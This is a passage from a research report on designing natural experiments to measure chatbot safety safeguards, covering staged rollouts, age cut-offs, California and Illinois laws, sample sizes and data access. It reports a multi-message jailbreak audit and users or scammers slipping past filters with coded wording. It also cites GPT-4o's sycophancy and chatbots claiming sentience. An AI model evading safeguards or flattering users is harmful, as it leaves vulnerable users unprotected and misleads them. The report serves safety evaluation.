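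In the 86 reports that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The researchers note this overlap, which resembles a natural experiment, but they say the pattern may only reflect growing use of chatbots and draw no causal conclusion from it.

The way the group gathered the reports could also have produced this pattern. It began collecting them in August 2025, when people would most easily have recalled harm from the preceding months, and harm that began near the end of the collection period had little time to appear. ChatGPT features in 68 percent of the reports, but it is also the most widely used chatbot, so this doesn't show that it is more dangerous than its rivals. The sycophantic update is a particularly poor explanation for harm that began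 over a span of six months, because OpenAI started to withdraw it within days. If the update had triggered many of these cases, they should cluster in late April and early May, but we can't test this with only 86 dates spread over several years, none more precise than the month.

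## How to design a natural experiment on a model safeguard

Most of the studies of AI products began after the company or government had made the change, when it was too late to choose a comparison group in advance or ask anyone to save the right data. Someone who knows about a change beforehand can do both. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) points out that a platform creates a natural experiment whenever it modifies its safety filters, and so does a government when it regulates AI. The right design depends on how the change reaches people.

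| Source of variation | Design | Plausible outcome | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout by country or product | Difference-in-differences | Crisis-line contacts | Other events in the countries that go first |
| Filter threshold | Regression discontinuity | Further attempts by the same user | A retrained filter moves the cut-off |
| Age 18 | Regression discontinuity | Hours of use, self-harm | Other things also change at 18 |
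| Outage | Interrupted time series with a comparison service | Crisis-line contacts by the hour | Few cases in a short outage |
| Forced model change | Difference-in-differences | Emotional reliance on the chatbot | Nobody keeps the old model |
| Account bans | Comparison of earlier and later bans | Reports from scam victims | New accounts and other services |
| California's SB 243 | Difference-in-differences between states | Teenagers' emergency visits for self-harm | Companies change the product nationwide |
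| Illinois's limits on AI therapy | Difference-in-differences between states | Use of therapy apps and therapists | General-purpose chatbots stay available |

An ordinary outage takes away the chatbot along with its safeguards, so researchers can use it to measure only the effect of access to the chatbot. If a filter failed for a few hours while the chatbot kept running, they could measure the effect of the filter alone, but few people would reach a crisis in that time. To study bans, researchers can use the delay before the company acts, as in the study of slow moderators on ChangeMyView. They can compare accounts that the company bans after two days with similar accounts that it bans only after five.

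A usage policy can also create a comparison group by exempting some material from a change. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, can cite ordinary Reddit communities, but Google's content policy bars them from citing sexually explicit ones. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) used the excluded communities as the control group and estimated that AI Overviews raised daily comments in the ordinary communities by 12 percent. The two groups attract different people, so their trends could differ for reasons unrelated to AI Overviews. Google had also given the summaries to all American users three months before the date the study treats as the start. But the same design could work for a safeguard that covers, for example, medical questions and not legal ones.

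### What the state laws offer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots but defines them by what they can do, such as sustaining a relationship over several conversations, so it probably applies to some general-purpose chatbots too. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis line. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

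A second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", replaces these rules for minors with stricter ones. The governor signed it on September 10, 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that operators will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties begin on July 1. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) does not delay the repeal of the old rules, so California will apparently not require the three-hour reminders in the first half of 2027. If some companies drop the reminders then and others keep them, researchers could compare their users. They would need to be careful, because companies that drop a protection for children as soon as they can may differ from the others in many ways.

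Comparing California with other states is difficult because a company may find it easier to change its product for the whole country. Teenagers in California and Nevada would then get the safeguard on the same day, and comparing them would show no effect even if the safeguard worked. Some other states also have similar laws. New York's came first, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, and Colorado passed a chatbot law in 2026. Before treating a state as unaffected, researchers should open accounts there and in California and check whether the chatbot treats the same messages differently.

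SB 243 will also require companies to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but this figure would be a poor outcome measure. The first reports, due from July 2027, will cover 2026, when the law already applied, so there will be no figure from before the law. The count will also rise if a company gains users or gets better at detecting crises.

Illinois's law took effect on August 1, 2025, the day it became law (Illinois General Assembly, *HB1806*, 2025). The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping, but they can't let it treat clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy.

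A depressed person in Illinois can therefore still confide in a general-purpose chatbot. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports from interviews that people often turn to these chatbots when they are alone and vulnerable. The law might therefore have a large effect on users of therapy apps but no visible effect on the state's population. OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 within days of the law, so researchers would need neighbouring states as a comparison group.

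### Two cut-offs at the age of 18

From July 2027, Adam's Law will limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day with a companion chatbot, unless a parent changes the settings. These limits will end on a user's eighteenth birthday. Comparing people just under and just over 18 would also pick up the effects of other changes at that age, such as leaving school. To remove those effects, researchers could measure the difference in outcomes between these groups before July 2027 and subtract it from the difference afterwards.

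This design needs exact birth dates. Under a related California law, phones will send apps one of four broad age groups instead of a birth date, and one of those groups combines 16- and 17-year-olds. A company that relies on this signal won't know how close someone in that group is to turning 18.

Another cut-off depends on a person's estimated age. OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that the model uses signals such as when someone is active and how old the account is. ChatGPT blocks sexual roleplay, depictions of self-harm and some other content for the accounts it flags. If OpenAI applies a fixed cut-off to the model's score, researchers could compare accounts on either side of it. This would avoid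 the problem with birthdays, because nothing else in a person's life changes when the score crosses the cut-off.

The design would be fuzzy because adults whom the model flags by mistake can regain full access by submitting a selfie, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). Researchers should keep these adults in the flagged group, since dropping them would leave it with a larger share of real teenagers than the group across the cut-off. The result would also apply only to accounts that the model finds hard to classify, which exclude those of 13-year-olds whose writing is typical of their age.

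*OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reported that the feature reached the European Union some weeks later than other places. This delay also allows a difference-in-differences comparison, but only for effects that appear quickly.

### A safeguard that reaches ten countries first

Imagine a company has a new self-harm safeguard for its chatbot. The old version gave suicidal users a phone number and changed the subject. The new one shows a button that calls a local crisis line, and the chatbot keeps talking with the user until they decide what to do. Ten countries get the new version on March 1, and ten others get it eight weeks later.

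Google has already evaluated a similar change to its search engine. When someone appears to be looking for child sexual abuse material, Google Search shows a warning box above the results in some countries. On February 12, 2025, Google replaced the box's message about how to report such material with one about the consequences of seeking it, and added links to therapy services. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that got the new box with five that had no box. In the nine countries, the share of search sessions in which the user made another such search after the first fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the other five (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0).

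The chatbot study needs an exact question because "the effect of the safeguard" can mean several different things. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes, among others, the effect of deploying one conversational system instead of another from the effect of a person having one conversation instead of another. A rollout by country lets researchers estimate the effect of deployment. The question is therefore how giving a country's users the new safeguard instead of the old one changes the amount of self-harm among them over eight weeks.

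The result includes effects on people who never see the button, such as users who hear about it and decide not to mention suicide. It doesn't show whether the old safeguard was better than no safeguard. Umbach and colleagues note the same limitation in their study, which compares a new warning with an old one.

### Choosing the comparison countries

The ten late countries are the natural comparison group, but researchers have to find out why they are late. If the company was waiting for translations, the rollout order probably has little to do with suicide. If it started with countries where families had sued it, the early countries may have had an unusually bad few months, and their figures would tend to improve even without the safeguard. Google's rollout order depended on where it had found a partner organisation that offered help, so the countries that went first may have had better services.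 In this case, the company could remove the problem by pairing similar countries and tossing a coin to decide which gets the safeguard first.

Researchers should also choose the countries before the launch. Google keeps detailed records of sensitive searches for only 90 days, and Umbach and colleagues did not choose their comparison countries until April 17, 2025. Their data could go back only to January 17, less than four weeks before the change. Their test found no difference in trends (p = 0.33), but with so few weeks of data it could easily have missed a moderate one. For the chatbot study, the company should save weekly totals for at least a year before the launch.

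A second comparison group guards against events that affect only some countries. Umbach and colleagues tried to use people in the same countries who searched in a language without the new box, such as Spanish speakers in the United States, but dropped this comparison because the two groups' trends already differed before the launch. Their check using only European countries did work and showed a somewhat larger reduction of 5.6 points.

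### The regression and the outcomes

With 20 countries and weekly data, the regression is:

log y(i,t) = α(i) + λ(t) + δ·D(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Here y(i,t) is the outcome per million people in country i in week t, and the other terms work as in the NetzDG example. We take the logarithm to compare percentage changes. Suppose crisis-line contacts rise 15 percent in the early countries, from 200 to 230, and 4 percent in the late ones, from 150 to 156. The estimated effect is a rise of about 10.6 percent, because 1.15 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.106.

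*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) uses a regression like this on monthly posts and estimates separate effects for different types of community. The chatbot study can likewise estimate separate effects for different topics of conversation. If the company advertised heavily in the early countries in March, conversations about both cooking and suicide would increase. Subtracting the effect on cooking from the effect on suicide removes the advertising's influence, provided that it brought in ordinary users.

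No single outcome is enough, because each can improve for a reason that has nothing to do with safety.

| Outcome | Hoped-for change | Another possible reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Users who express suicidal intent to the chatbot | Fall | They stop telling the chatbot |
| Taps on the crisis-line button | Rise | Some of them would have called anyway |
| Contacts with crisis lines | Rise | More people are in crisis |
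| Emergency visits for self-harm | Fall | Hospitals change how they record cases |

The first two outcomes are measured inside the product and the last two outside it. Google's study shows why both are useful. Users clicked a help link in only 0.73 percent of the treated sessions. Several helplines shared their visitor counts, which rose by about one visitor a day in Ireland, 33 in the United Kingdom and 58 in Germany when the new box appeared, although the German estimate was very imprecise. People therefore did use the links. But the counts for Ireland and the United Kingdom include only visitors who came through the box, so they don't measure whether more people reached the helplines in total. For the chatbot study, researchers should ask crisis lines for their total number of contacts as well as the number that came from the chatbot.

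The choice of denominator also matters. In the sixth week after Google's launch, Danish police arrested a well-known former politician in a child abuse case, and curious people searched for the news. Many searched only once, which lowered the share of repeat searches in the comparison group and briefly made the new box look less effective. The chatbot study should divide by the number of people who used the product before the launch, not by the number of conversations that a classifier flags, because a news story can suddenly inflate the number of flagged conversations.

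### Checks, and results that would count against the safeguard

Before the launch, the early and late countries should show similar trends, and repeating the analysis with a pretend launch on an earlier date should find no effect. Leaving out one country at a time shows whether the result depends on any single country. Researchers can also recompute the effect with the countries randomly reassigned to the early and late groups. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten early countries out of 20, so if the real choice gives a larger effect than almost all the others, chance is an unlikely explanation.

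The eight-week delay allows one more check. When the late countries get the safeguard, their figures should move in the same direction as the early countries' figures did, and the gap between the groups should close. Corpus and colleagues saw something like this in the Change.org study, where petitions in Australia and the other countries again followed parallel trends once all of them had the AI tool. If the gap stays open, something else probably caused it, unless the safeguard's effects take many weeks to build up. Eight weeks may be barely enough time for the full effect to appear, since the effect of Google's new box became statistically significant after about two weeks and levelled off after about seven.

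Before the launch, the researchers should write down which results would count against the safeguard. A rise in emergency visits for self-harm in the early countries, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, would be evidence of harm. A fall in both crisis-line contacts and the number of users who mention suicide would also be evidence of harm, because it would suggest that people had stopped asking anyone for help.

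A precise null result can also count against the safeguard. Suppose the company expects the safeguard to raise crisis-line contacts by 10 percent. An estimate of zero with an interval from −3 to +3 percent would show that the safeguard does much less than the company hoped. With an interval from −15 to +15 percent, we would learn almost nothing, and the company should not present the result as evidence that the safeguard is harmless.

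### How many users the study needs

A common rule gives the number of users that each group needs:

n per group ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of users with the outcome, and d is the smallest difference the study should be able to detect. The factor of 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, and it gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level.

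Take OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To detect a relative fall of 10 percent, from 0.15 to 0.135 percent, the study needs:

16 × 0.0015 × 0.9985 ÷ 0.00015² ≈ 1.07 million users per group

Detecting a fall of 5 percent takes four times as many people as detecting a fall of 10 percent. Difference-in-differences also subtracts the figures from before the launch, which adds their random noise to the estimate. If the periods before and after the launch are equally long, and different people are in crisis in each, the number of people needed doubles. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but a small companion app does not.

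The formula assumes that the company assigns users one at a time. When it assigns whole countries, the countries' rates also drift apart for reasons of their own. If the typical country's rate drifts by 5 percent over the eight weeks, the drift adds this much uncertainty to a comparison of ten countries with ten others:

standard error from drift = 5% × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 2.2%

For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent fall, the study's total standard error must be no more than about 3.6 percent (10 ÷ 2.8). Drift now accounts for some of that error, so the study needs about 1.75 million users per group instead of 1.07 million. With three countries in each group, drift alone gives a standard error of 4.1 percent, so no number of users would be enough.

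Classifier errors can raise the number much further. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited conversations with Ash, an emotional support chatbot made by the company that employs most of them. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing how an AI grader had labelled them. The grader flagged all six that mentioned suicide or self-harm, and wrongly flagged five of the other 594 (0.84 percent).

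That is a good result for an app where one conversation in a hundred concerns self-harm. But if only 0.15 percent of users express suicidal intent, a grader with the same rate of false alarms would flag about 0.99 percent of users, and only about one in seven of them would be a real case. A 10 percent fall in real cases would reduce the number of flagged users by only 1.5 percent, so the study would need about 7 million users per group. Clinicians could review the flagged conversations to remove most of the false alarms, which would bring the required number of users back down. With 1.07 million users in each group, they would have to read conversations from about 21,000 people.

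### Why national figures barely move

Emergency visits for self-harm are closer to what we care about than anything a user writes, but most of them have nothing to do with a chatbot. Suppose that 20 percent of cases involve the chatbot in some way and that the safeguard averts 5 percent of those:

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

The national figure falls by 1 percent. If the early countries would otherwise have had 10,000 cases in the eight weeks, they have 9,900. Chance typically moves a count of 10,000 by about 100 in either direction, so a drop of that size would be hard to tell from chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the study would need about 157,000 cases in each group of countries. If national rates also drifted by 2 percent on their own, it would need more than 60 countries in each group.

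Because of this dilution, flat national figures are weak evidence about whether a safeguard works. A safeguard that prevented one in twenty chatbot-related injuries would be well worth having, but its effect would not show up in these statistics.

Researchers can reduce the dilution by looking only at cases that a chatbot could have influenced. If hospitals or crisis lines asked people whether they had discussed their plans with a chatbot, the expected fall among those who said yes would be 5 percent instead of 1 percent. The study would need about 6,300 such cases per group, or some 31,000 cases in total, a fifth of the earlier number. The answers would be biased, because someone who has just pressed the chatbot's call button is more likely to mention the chatbot. Looking only at young people would also help if they use chatbots more than others do.

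### When the product changes during the study

Unannounced model updates are a bigger problem in an eight-week study than in Naito's, which covered only the first 48 hours after GPT-4o's withdrawal to avoid them. If the early countries get a new model in the third week, the study will mix the new model's effect with the safeguard's. Parikh and colleagues describe a chatbot as one exposure with many versions, which also differ from user to user because the chatbot adapts to each person.

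As with Meta's election trials, the best remedy is a dated log of the company's changes in each country. Outsiders can build a rough substitute by sending the same test messages from every country each day, repeating each message several times because replies vary, and looking for sudden shifts. If a new model arrives everywhere on the same day, the regression's time effects remove any effect it has equally in every country. The safeguard may still work better with one model than with the other, so researchers should estimate its effect separately for the weeks before and after the switch.

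A second product change during the study period can alter the effect being measured. Zhang and colleagues found that AI Overviews raised activity most in Reddit communities built around opinions and personal experience, but that most of their extra gain over other communities disappeared after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions. A single average over the whole period would not have accurately described the effect of either version of the product.

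Companies also release several safeguards at once, sometimes because a law requires it. Starting July 1, 2027, Adam's Law will require companies to turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations for many children, stop its push notifications, limit their time and have a crisis protocol. A study of these changes can estimate only their combined effect. To separate the effects, a company could introduce the safeguards in a different order in different countries. With two safeguards, some countries would have neither for a while, some one and some both, so the study could also test whether the two interfere with each other.

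Without the company's help, researchers can look for people whom only one part of the package should affect. A one-hour session limit makes little difference to a teenager who never stays longer than 20 minutes. If such teenagers change their behaviour after July 1, another part is probably responsible.

### When users leave or find a way around

Some users may switch to a rival chatbot because of a new safeguard. If 1,500 users in the countries that get it first would have expressed suicidal intent and 300 of them switch, the company will record a 20 percent fall even though nobody is safer. Counting crisis-line contacts and emergency visits by place of residence partly solves this problem, because the counts include people who switched. Researchers can find out where those people went by recruiting a panel before the launch and recording which chatbots its members use, much as the study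 of Parler's shutdown tracked a panel's use of fringe services.

Some users keep using the product and find ways around the safeguard. A new filter against scam messages might block half of them in the first week but only a tenth by the eighth, once scammers have learned which wording gets through. Researchers should report the effect for each week, because an average over all eight would overstate the lasting benefit. If the filter launches in some countries before others, they should also ask for a longer gap between the launches, because the comparison ends when the later countries get the filter. Skilled testers who try to defeat the filter every month can show whether it is getting easier to evade. The best outcome to measure is one recorded outside the product, such as the number of people who report losing money to a scam, because scammers who hide their intentions from a chatbot still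 cannot hide their victims' losses.

Scammers in the early countries could also use virtual private networks to appear to be elsewhere, as many Italians did during the ban on ChatGPT. Assigning people by the country where they opened their account, instead of where they seem to be today, limits this problem.

### When the safeguard changes what people say

A self-harm safeguard can distort the data used to measure its effect. Under Adam's Law, a company that detects a credible and imminent threat of suicide may notify the parents of a child whose account is linked to theirs, and it must tell such children that this can happen. Some of them will stop telling the chatbot how they feel. If one in five suicidal teenagers does so, the recorded number falls by 20 percent even though their feelings haven't changed. The same problem could affect studies of OpenAI's feature that alerts a trusted friend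 or relative.

Outcomes from outside the product also help here, as do anonymous surveys that ask a random sample of users about suicidal thoughts and assure them that nobody will be notified. If the survey finds as many suicidal users as before while the chat logs show fewer, the safeguard has probably made people stop mentioning suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. When the company has not announced a safeguard, researchers can also compare each user's first mention of suicide, which comes before they have seen how the chatbot now reacts. That comparison stops being useful once news of the safeguard spreads.

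Other users keep talking about suicide, but in terms a classifier doesn't recognise. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of Ash who had invented symbols for self-harm and colours for degrees of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, the safety classifier did not flag the messages. As with coded hate speech, the remedy is for clinicians to read a random sample of all conversations, not only flagged ones, from each group of countries before and after the launch.

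The grading can change as well as the users. In their audit, Stamatis and colleagues had an AI grader read each conversation four times. Among 10,000 conversations from September 2025, they flagged any conversation in which at least one reading raised a concern, and found 576. Among 10,000 from December, they required at least three readings to raise a concern, and found 224. Under the December rule, September had 258 flagged conversations, so the real decrease in conversations about self-harm was 13 percent, not the 61 percent implied by comparing 576 with 224.

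Researchers can fix this by rescoring the old and new logs together with a single frozen grader, which they have to arrange before the company deletes the older logs. Freezing the grader keeps the standard constant, but the grader will miss new codes and slang as readily as it missed the old ones, so it doesn't replace the clinicians' random sample.

### Rare catastrophes

None of these designs can measure whether a filter prevents something like a biological attack. When no such event occurs in n independent cases, researchers can still calculate how high the risk might be. If each case has a probability p of leading to an attack, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of seeing none is about:

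upper bound = 3 ÷ n

If a million dangerous requests lead to no attacks, the risk per request could still be as high as 3 in a million, according to the rule of three. Another 100 million such requests over the following years could then lead to as many as 300 attacks. The calculation also assumes that all requests carry the same risk, but nearly all the danger may come from a handful of capable people, and a million requests from curious students are weak evidence about them.

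The audit of Ash shows how the choice of n can make a bound look better than it is. In a random sample of 600 conversations, the chatbot gave crisis resources in all six that called for them. Stamatis and colleagues therefore put the upper bound for missed cases at 3 in 600, or 0.5 percent of all conversations. But the chatbot could have missed a case only in those six conversations, and zero misses in six is compatible with a chatbot that misses up to 39 percent of the people who need help.

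Even a very low upper bound would not show that a safeguard works, because there were probably no attacks without it either. Suppose that without the filter there would be one AI-assisted attack every 20 years on average, and that the filter halves this rate. The chance of five years without an attack is then 78 percent without the filter and 88 percent with it, so five such years would be very little evidence that the filter works. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, we would need about 940 years of data with the filter and 940 without it. There is also no comparison group, since an attack in one country can harm people in every country.

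For these risks, researchers can study only the steps that come before the harm. They can measure how often people ask for dangerous help, how many of those requests get past the filter, how long skilled testers need to defeat it, and whether the answers help a novice do better at a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Natural experiments can help with some of these measurements. For example, comparing users whose requests score just above and just below the filter's threshold could show whether people give up or rephrase when a request is blocked.

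Such intermediate outcomes are better for showing that a safeguard is weak than for showing that it prevents harm. If testers get past the filter in ten minutes, researchers can conclude, without waiting for an attack, that it will not stop a determined attacker. If testers fail for months, the filter has removed one route, but this may not prevent harm, because an attacker might use another model or a textbook, or might never have been able to carry out the plan.

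A company can also use intermediate outcomes to measure how much the filter hinders legitimate users. Refusals of ordinary biology questions are common enough to count, and a staged rollout could show whether students and researchers get less done when the filter becomes stricter. The company can therefore measure this burden quite precisely, but its estimate of the filter's benefit still depends on judgement about how many people would attempt an attack and what else would stop them.

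## What data such studies need and who can get it

Researchers can design a study of a chatbot safeguard, but they can rarely carry it out without the company's records. Outsiders usually don't know exactly when a filter changed, which users got the new version, or how close an unblocked request came to the cut-off. Hospitals and police hold the best records of harm, but those records seldom show who used a chatbot, so an evaluation has to combine them with the company's records.

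### The minimum for each design

| Design | Records it depends on |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | The date each country or product got the change, and outcomes in every group before and after |
| Regression discontinuity | Each case's score when the system acted, the cut-off at that time, what the system did, and later outcomes on both sides |
| Synthetic control | The same outcome for many unaffected countries or services, over a long period before the change |
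| Interrupted time series | The exact start and end of the event, and outcomes by hour or day |
| Comparison of early and late bans | When the company detected each violation, when it acted, and what the user did in between |
| Holdout group | Which group the company put each user in, including users who later left |

Every design also needs a dated log of model versions and safeguard changes. For each change, the log should give the time, the countries and products affected, the share of users who got it, and any reversal. It should cover filters and their cut-offs as well as models, because a company can alter a chatbot's behavior without changing the model itself.

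The company also has to record which users in the comparison group would have encountered the safeguard. Suppose a new crisis button appears when a classifier detects suicidal intent. If the company runs the classifier only in the countries that have the button, researchers can't find similar users elsewhere. The company could also run the classifier in the other countries and save the results, while users there keep the old safeguard.

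Regression discontinuity has a similar requirement. If a filter blocks requests that score above 0.9 and the company saves only blocked requests, researchers can see what users did after a score of 0.91 but have nothing to compare it with. The study of deleted Facebook comments used scores within 0.05 of a threshold, so a company could save only the scores from 0.85 to 0.95 and a small random sample of the rest. It should save the original scores in case it later retrains the classifier.

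Researchers also need a stable pseudonymous identifier, a code that stands for the same user over time without revealing their name. Without it, they can't tell whether 300 flagged conversations came from 300 people or from 30 people who had ten each. They also can't tell whether someone who encountered the safeguard returned a month later in a worse state. People who chat without an account have no such code, so the company should at least report how many conversations are left out for this reason.

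Researchers can link these records to health or crime data by place or by person. Linking by place requires only the date when each region got the safeguard and the region's totals for an outcome such as emergency visits. It involves no personal data, but regional totals dilute any effect, as national totals do.

Linking by person avoids this problem but is much harder. The company and the hospital system could each use the same secret key to turn a shared identifier, such as a health number, into a code. A third organisation would match the codes, delete them and give researchers a table showing only each person's exposure and outcome. But chatbot companies don't normally know their users' health numbers, so they would have to ask, and many users would refuse.

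### What the Canadian audit could not separate

The lack of reliable information about model versions already limits simpler studies. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI would produce harmful content when pressed over several messages. They ran 420 attacks covering six categories of harm from a proposed Canadian law, and 145 fully succeeded.

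For every chatbot except Meta AI, the researchers ran the same attacks through the consumer app and through the API, the interface that other software uses to reach a company's model. The API generally has fewer safeguards, so the difference between the two should show how much protection the app adds. ChatGPT produced the harmful content in 62 percent of attacks through the API and 38 percent of attacks through the app.

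But the API test used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5.

| Successful attacks on ChatGPT | Through the API | In the app |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 62% | No result |
| The models that the app served | No result | 38% |

If attacks on the app's models would have succeeded 62 percent of the time without the app's filters, the filters explain the whole difference. If the rate would have been 38 percent, the filters did nothing, and if it would have been 80 percent, they did far more than the audit suggests. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right.

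Running more attacks would not have solved this, because the audit lacked a comparison. OpenAI could make one by testing the app's models without the app's filters. Outsiders could do much the same if OpenAI showed which model answered each message and offered the same version through its API.

The same gap would prevent a natural experiment from isolating a safeguard's effect. If OpenAI added a filter in the same week it moved users to a smaller model, a before-and-after study of real users would also have only two of the four cells: the larger model without the filter and the smaller model with it.

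### What each route to the data permits

| Route | What researchers can learn | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting public posts | How some users react to a change | Private conversations and people who don't post |
| Company summaries and datasets | Broad changes in how people use a chatbot | Individual users over time |
| Logs donated by users | What happened in whole conversations | People who don't volunteer |
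| Incident reports | Kinds of harm nobody was looking for | The number of people exposed |
| Joint studies with a company | Effects estimated with any of the designs above | Independence from the company |
| Evaluators inside a company | How safeguards work and when they changed | Outcomes outside the product |
| Legal rights | Answers to questions a company would rather not study | Speed, and services the law doesn't cover |

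Most studies of Replika, GPT-4o and Grok relied on public posts. This worked fairly well for Grok because people asked it for images in public. But most chatbot conversations are private, so public posts contain only what people choose to say about them.

Researchers have also lost much of their access to public posts. X ended its free research access in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X now charges high fees, which would make studies like the comparison of German and Austrian tweets much more expensive to repeat. Meta now offers approved researchers its Content Library, but researchers have complained that access is harder to get than it was for CrowdTangle. They also generally have to analyse the posts in a controlled environment, which makes it difficult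 to link the posts to other records.

In a recent settlement over harm to young users, Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to give American teenagers default time limits and restrictions on late-night use. The British government expects similar protections for British users, according to Boutopoulou. If Britain gets them later, its teenagers could serve as a comparison group until then, but only if researchers can get usage data from both countries.

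### Logs and reports from users

Users can give researchers their own conversations without the company's permission. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used logs containing 391,562 messages, obtained from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The researchers developed 28 categories, had a language model label the messages with them, and checked a sample of 560 messages by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs.

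No company summary gives this much detail about what happens in harmful conversations. But Moore and colleagues recruited participants through a support group, news coverage and word of mouth, and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The percentages therefore describe a few severe cases and can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are. The study also can't establish whether the chatbot caused the delusions, because it includes no similar users without delusions for comparison.

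Dated logs could support a stronger design if researchers recruited people before anything went wrong. Researchers could ask a random sample of chatbot users to donate their logs and answer questions about their mood every month. When a company changed a safeguard, they could compare participants who had received the change with those who had not yet received it. Parikh and colleagues sketch a related study that would follow teenagers with no earlier diagnosis of depression for a year, tracking their chatbot use through app-usage logs and self-reports and recording new episodes of depression.

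Such a panel would work best for common outcomes such as loneliness or hours of use. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, a panel of 10,000 would include about 15 such users. People in crisis may also be less willing than others to share their conversations.

Incident reports can reveal rare problems in a very large population, but existing collections are of limited use for evaluating one product. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that public incident databases mostly collect news events about AI in general. Flaw reports, such as those that companies reward through bug bounties, usually lead to fixing one problem at a time.

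Dai and colleagues propose a system in which anyone affected by a particular product can report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports and act when a pattern appeared. In April 2025, complaints on social media similarly helped OpenAI notice that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. But sycophancy affected many users and produced funny, shareable examples, while a fault that harms a small group undramatically might never attract attention.

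Even an ideal reporting system would need usage figures. Suppose reports of a certain harm rise from 30 to 60 after an update, while the number of users grows from 10 million to 15 million. The rate rises only from 3 to 4 per million, so user growth accounts for much of the increase. News coverage could explain the rest by prompting more people to report. Similarly, descriptions of emotional support became more common in posts on ChatGPT's Reddit community after GPT-4o's release, but Dai and colleagues say that stronger causal claims are impossible, especially without data on actual use.

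### Summaries, joint studies and evaluators inside companies

Companies have that usage data and publish some of it in summary form. Anthropic's Clio system groups similar conversations, then has the company's model Claude describe each group. Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, which has data on the kinds of work people do with Claude. Such summaries let researchers discover unexpected uses of a chatbot without reading anyone's conversations.

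Company reports that use software to group conversations by topic are less useful for measuring the effect of a safeguard. If the software forms new groups for each batch, "relationship advice" in March may not mean the same thing as "relationship advice" in May. The company could sort both months' conversations into the same categories and publish weekly counts by country. Researchers could then compare countries with and without a safeguard change, but they still couldn't follow individual users.

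Company data also leave out people who don't use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking using only people who buy cigarettes. The omission matters a great deal when researchers want to know whether chatbots make people's mental health better or worse, but less when they want to compare an old safeguard with a new one among existing users.

Joint studies between companies and outside researchers have produced much of the best evidence on social media, including the Facebook comment study and Meta's election trials. The company can supply scores, random assignment and complete histories that outsiders could not collect. But it also decides which questions to allow, and it can decline a study if it expects an embarrassing answer.

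Evaluators who work inside a company may gain more lasting access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

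OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

It isn't clear that either arrangement lets evaluators follow individual users over time. Employee-like access could include the records needed for this, while an agreed scope could exclude them. Even complete access to the company's systems would not show who later went to hospital, because the company doesn't have that information. Embedded evaluators could still help with a natural experiment by checking that the log of changes is complete and that the company assigned users to groups as it said.

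### A legal right to data in Europe

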